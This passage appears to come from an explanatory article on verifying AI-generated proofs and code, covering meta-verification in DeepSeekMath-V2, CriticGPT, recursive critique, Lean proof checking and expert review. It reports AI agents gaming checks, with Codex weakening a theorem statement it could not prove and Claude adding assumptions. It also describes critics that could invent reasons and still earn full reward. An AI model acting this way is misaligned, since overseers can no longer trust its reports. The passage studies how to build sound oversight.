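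OSVERIFY still missed 42% of those wrong proofs. Training the second stage only reduced this to 38%. On another benchmark, the second stage was already catching nearly everything it could, so training it brought no improvement. Most of the remaining misses were faults that the first stage never proposed.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek used meta-verification to train a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how they first trained a critic. Experts scored a set of AI-written proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The critic had to describe a proof's faults and then score it. If its reply had the right format, its reward was

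1 − |critic's score − expert's score|.

Because this reward didn't account for the faults, the critic could score a flawed proof correctly, invent the reasons and still earn full reward.

To close this loophole, experts rated some of the critic's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. If the meta-verifier follows its instructions correctly, the rewards for reviewing a proof with an expert score of 0 are:

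| Critic's review | Original reward | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0, real faults only | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, some faults real and some invented | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, invented faults only | 1 | 0 |
| Score 1, no faults reported | 0 | 0 |

On proofs kept out of training, the average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the critic had been trained to raise them, so some of the gain could be critic capture one level up. Expert ratings of analyses from before and after the change would be better evidence. Even if the critic's explanations improved, its scores were no more accurate than before.

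The researchers then trained a generator to write a proof and review it in the same reply. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-review 24%. A worthless proof could receive a reward of 0.24 if the self-review rated it as worthless, but nothing if the review rated it as perfect. Without this training, the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the critic could easily find flaws.

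### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and labelling new proofs took experts longer. Shao and colleagues automated the work in three steps:

1. The critic writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports faults *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The software looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis has produced a valid fault, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the software discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

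For example, suppose *n* is 8 and *k* is 2, and three analyses score a proof 0, one scores it 0.5 and four score it 1. If two of the three zeros are valid, the proof gets a 0. If only one is valid, the proof goes to an expert or is thrown out. If all four critical analyses fail their checks, it gets a 1.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no figures.

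The procedure is much better at removing invented faults than at finding missed ones. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. While experts were scoring the proofs, a critic that missed a fatal flaw still lost its reward, as in the last row of the table. With automatic labels, a flawed proof gets a 1 if all *n* analyses miss the flaw. A later version of the critic that finds the flaw and scores the proof 0 then gets no reward.

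As with other repeated reviews, increasing *n* helps only with flaws that the critic sometimes finds. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will all miss it 53% of the time.

### One model in every role

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the same model could both review proofs and check reviews after the first round. The generator started as a copy of the critic. From the second round, the critic started from a model that combined the skills of both. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its training critic separate from the reviewer it ships.

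Using one model for several jobs can still help, since it may miss a flaw in a long proof but recognise it when an analysis points it out. But the meta-verifier's review is now circular too, because a model that accepts a false lemma may overrule an analysis that questions it. The independent information in this system came from experts, who scored the first proofs, rated the first analyses and spot-checked the automatic labels.

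Experts also judged that the model had solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 4 of the 6 from China's 2024 olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Across the three competitions, the model fully solved 20 problems, and its proof of each one passed all 64 automatic reviews. On the other four, it usually identified the real errors in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the critic worked on competition mathematics, though four failures are too few to estimate how often it misses errors.

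Other results depend on the system's own critic. It graded the proofs in the 91-problem comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in the experiment where proofs improved with repeated revision. The comparison probably favours DeepSeek, because its generator was trained to satisfy this critic and the other models were not. The expert grades are more convincing, although the experts worked for the project.

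### Counting what the critic missed

A critic can be penalised for missing a fault only if someone knows the fault is there. OpenAI therefore trained CriticGPT, an early code-reviewing model, partly on bugs that people had inserted. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

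CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who took about 50 minutes per example. The researchers acknowledge that inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally. They also tested natural bugs, but only ones that a person had already caught.

Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They also reported fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they were doing much the same job as DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

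CriticGPT was also useful for checking people. OpenAI had it review ChatGPT training data that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and a critique can persuade people of a fault that isn't there.

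Later systems differ in how they handle missed faults. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends meta-verification to images, but its critic has to explain only its rejections, so a wrong approval leaves no explanation to check. *ScalePRM* (2025) also instructs the second model to check whether the first missed any errors. This requires it to review the work again, so it loses the advantage of judging a stated fault. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the critic's report with errors marked by experts, so missing the first fatal error counts against the critic. This is the most direct solution, but it requires experts to annotate every proof.

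### Critics of critics of critics

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested whether further levels of critique help. People answered multiple-choice questions alone, after reading two earlier attempts, after also reading two critiques of those attempts, or after also reading two critiques of the critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy across these four conditions rose from 66% to 83%, 91% and 94%.

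Much of this gain came from the extra work at each level. With the same total effort, a majority vote among second-level critics reached 91.2% and one third-level critic reached 93.8%, a difference of less than two questions out of 64.

AI critics gained much less. On questions that two small, older models found hard, a third-level critic given one right and one wrong critique chose the right answer only about half the time. When both critiques were wrong, it found the right answer less than 3% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but the result suggests that when critics at one level share an error, the next level is unlikely to correct it.

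### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

Some checks get their information by running the work, deriving it from axioms or having an expert examine it:

| Check | What it settles | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Whether a program gives the expected results on the inputs tried | Whether the inputs cover real use and the expected results are right |
| Formal proof checker | Whether a formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
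| Expert review of a random sample | Roughly how often approved work is wrong by the expert's standard | Whether the expert missed something, and who is right when expert and critic disagree |

A failed test is strong evidence of a fault if the expected result is correct. A pass is weaker evidence that the program works, as in the earlier case of the program that turned decimals into whole numbers. If the generator also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task may affect both the tests and the program.

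A proof checked in Lean covers every case the formal statement describes, but that statement may not match the original problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set is non-empty, which makes the statement false. Another reverses the order of "there exists" and "for every", so it means only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Lean would accept a proof of this version, even though the proof wouldn't show that the function attains a maximum.

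AI agents sometimes change a statement to make it easier to prove. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex formalise a proof that needed Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables. Codex couldn't prove the theorem, so it substituted the one-variable version. After the researchers reminded it of their instructions, it restored the full statement and marked the proof as missing, and a specialised mathematics agent then supplied the proof. In other cases, Claude added assumptions that it should have proved. Tekriwal and colleagues conclude that experts still have to check the formal statements.

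Translating proofs into formal language is less reliable for incorrect steps, which are the ones a critic needs to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2% of 1,038 correct steps but for 19% of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the software had repaired a small mistake because Lean wouldn't accept the statement otherwise, so the proof checker evaluated a better step than the student had written.

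For the same reason, a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about a polynomial with a proof that factored the polynomial incorrectly. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. They also compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the written version requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result requires five, so it is weaker. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But Lean hasn't checked the stronger estimate, which matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse it.

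Software can catch some bad translations. If a problem has only one correct answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test on several translation models. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements, and two different answers for 5.4%. About 12% of the statements with an accepted answer were thus provably wrong, and the test can't detect a wrong statement that still allows only one answer. *FaithSieve* (2026) instead has a model judge whether the statement matches the original text, which covers more kinds of error but makes the final check depend on an AI critic again.

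The problem is much smaller when people have already agreed on the formal statement. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, which nobody could realistically review by hand. But the theorem's statement is short, and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) reports a fix for a bug that could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports another bug that did. A separately written checker did not have this second bug but had a different one, and a researcher showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Running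 two checkers is still worthwhile, because a false proof then has to get past both, and developers can permanently fix any bug they find.

### When experts are the last check

Expert review works for more kinds of tasks than tests or formal proofs, but experts also make mistakes. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined olympiad solutions that human graders had marked correct but AI critics had rejected, in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. In 27 of 50 cases from three strong models, the critic had found a critical error that the graders missed. With a weaker model, 18 of 20 rejections were nonsense. An operator should therefore have someone re-examine the work when a strong critic and an expert disagree, instead of automatically counting the critic as wrong. Re-examining disagreements won't reveal errors that both missed.

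Critics can also save experts a great deal of time. If a share *g* of candidates is good, the average number an expert must read for each good one that passes the critic is

1 + (1 − *g*)*m* / [*g*(1 − *r*)].

If 1% of candidates were good and 5% of the good ones were wrongly rejected, OSVERIFY's 42% miss rate on research-level proofs would mean reading about 45 accepted candidates to find each good one. With simple voting's 64% miss rate, it would be about 68.

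OSVERIFY's researchers also used it to review 11 mathematics preprints by OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main results still held after the corrections. In another paper, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Experts could settle these cases because they had a specific fault to examine, but a preprint with no reported faults would still need a full review.

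### Where the regress stops

No check is perfect, so the regress of checking each checker ends only in practice, once the last check is reliable enough given the harm a mistake could do. That last check must rely on something other than another model's opinion. It must also cover work the critic approved without comment, either all of it or a random sample.

People must be able to confirm that the check measures what they want. They can do this for a theorem of a few lines, but much less easily for a large set of tests that an AI model wrote. The generator must also be unable to change the check, whether by weakening a theorem, editing a test or, in a system that rewrites its own instructions, altering the rules that decide which changes to keep. If the generator trains on the results, the operator also needs a separate check that is kept out of training.

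Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem comes close to meeting these conditions. Most code, advice and research does not, because nobody can write down in advance everything that a good result requires. The last check on such work is usually an expert reading a sample. This lets the operator estimate how often approved work is wrong, but gives no assurance about any piece the expert didn't read.
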